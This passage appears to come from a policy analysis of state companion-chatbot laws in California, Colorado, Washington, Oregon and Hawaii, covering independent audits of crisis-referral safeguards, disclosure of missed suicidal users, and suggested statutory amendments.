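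The auditor may see all the documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, and must describe the operator's safeguards and the tests used to check whether they work. An operator that had done a missed-case audit would therefore have to show it to an independent expert, who could check how the operator drew the sample and applied the weights. This would improve on the yearly referral count, which no state requires an outsider to verify.

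However, the act does not require the operator to carry out such an audit. An auditor who found a written crisis protocol and a few successful tests might have nothing more to ask for. The audits also examine only compliance with Adam's Law, so an auditor has no duty to check the referral count under SB 243 and no reason to look at adults' conversations.

Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in active use worldwide, and most of them probably earn far less than $500 million a year.

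That earlier version would also have required the attorney general to write procedures for auditors and requirements for their reports by 2028. The final act leaves the method largely to the auditor. It contains two alternative audit sections, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) says the bill sets up an enrolment process for auditors and minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September 2026, so the shorter section should apply. The longer section would have required auditors to describe their methodology and certify their results under penalty of perjury. The shorter one omits both requirements, presumably because its drafters expected AB 1405 to cover auditors' conduct.

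The public will see only a high-level summary on the company's website, due within 90 days of the audit. The attorney general receives a somewhat fuller summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Protecting trade secrets justifies some of this secrecy, but not withholding the number of conversations an auditor read or the share of suicidal users the software missed. The legislature could require both figures in the public summary.

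### What the statutes would need to add

Colorado could adopt most of the standard without a new law. The Attorney General can already require "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of an operator's safeguards. The final rules could specify the estimate of missed users, set a minimum audit sample, and replace company-size bands with the actual number of active accounts.

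California's legislature would have to amend SB 243, because the law limits the yearly report to the items it lists. An operator that wanted to disclose its number of users would have to publish it elsewhere. The amendment should also specify that the figures cover users in California, and extend the audits to adults and to the yearly report.

Washington and Oregon have operators publish on their own websites, so their legislatures would need to name a body to collect and check the figures. Hawaii already has a body to receive the figures but would need to require their publication. In every state, the law should protect audit results from use in lawsuits, within limits modeled on aviation's reporting scheme. Without that protection, companies will have good reason to do the audit badly.

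The states do not have to pass identical laws. If every state accepted reports written for another state, as Colorado's draft would, an operator could prepare one set of measures, with separate figures for each state's users.

California's first referral counts are due in July 2027, and its first audits are due up to eighteen months later. Until those audits, Colorado's proposed power to demand the records behind a figure would probably be the most direct check on what companies report, if the final rules keep it.
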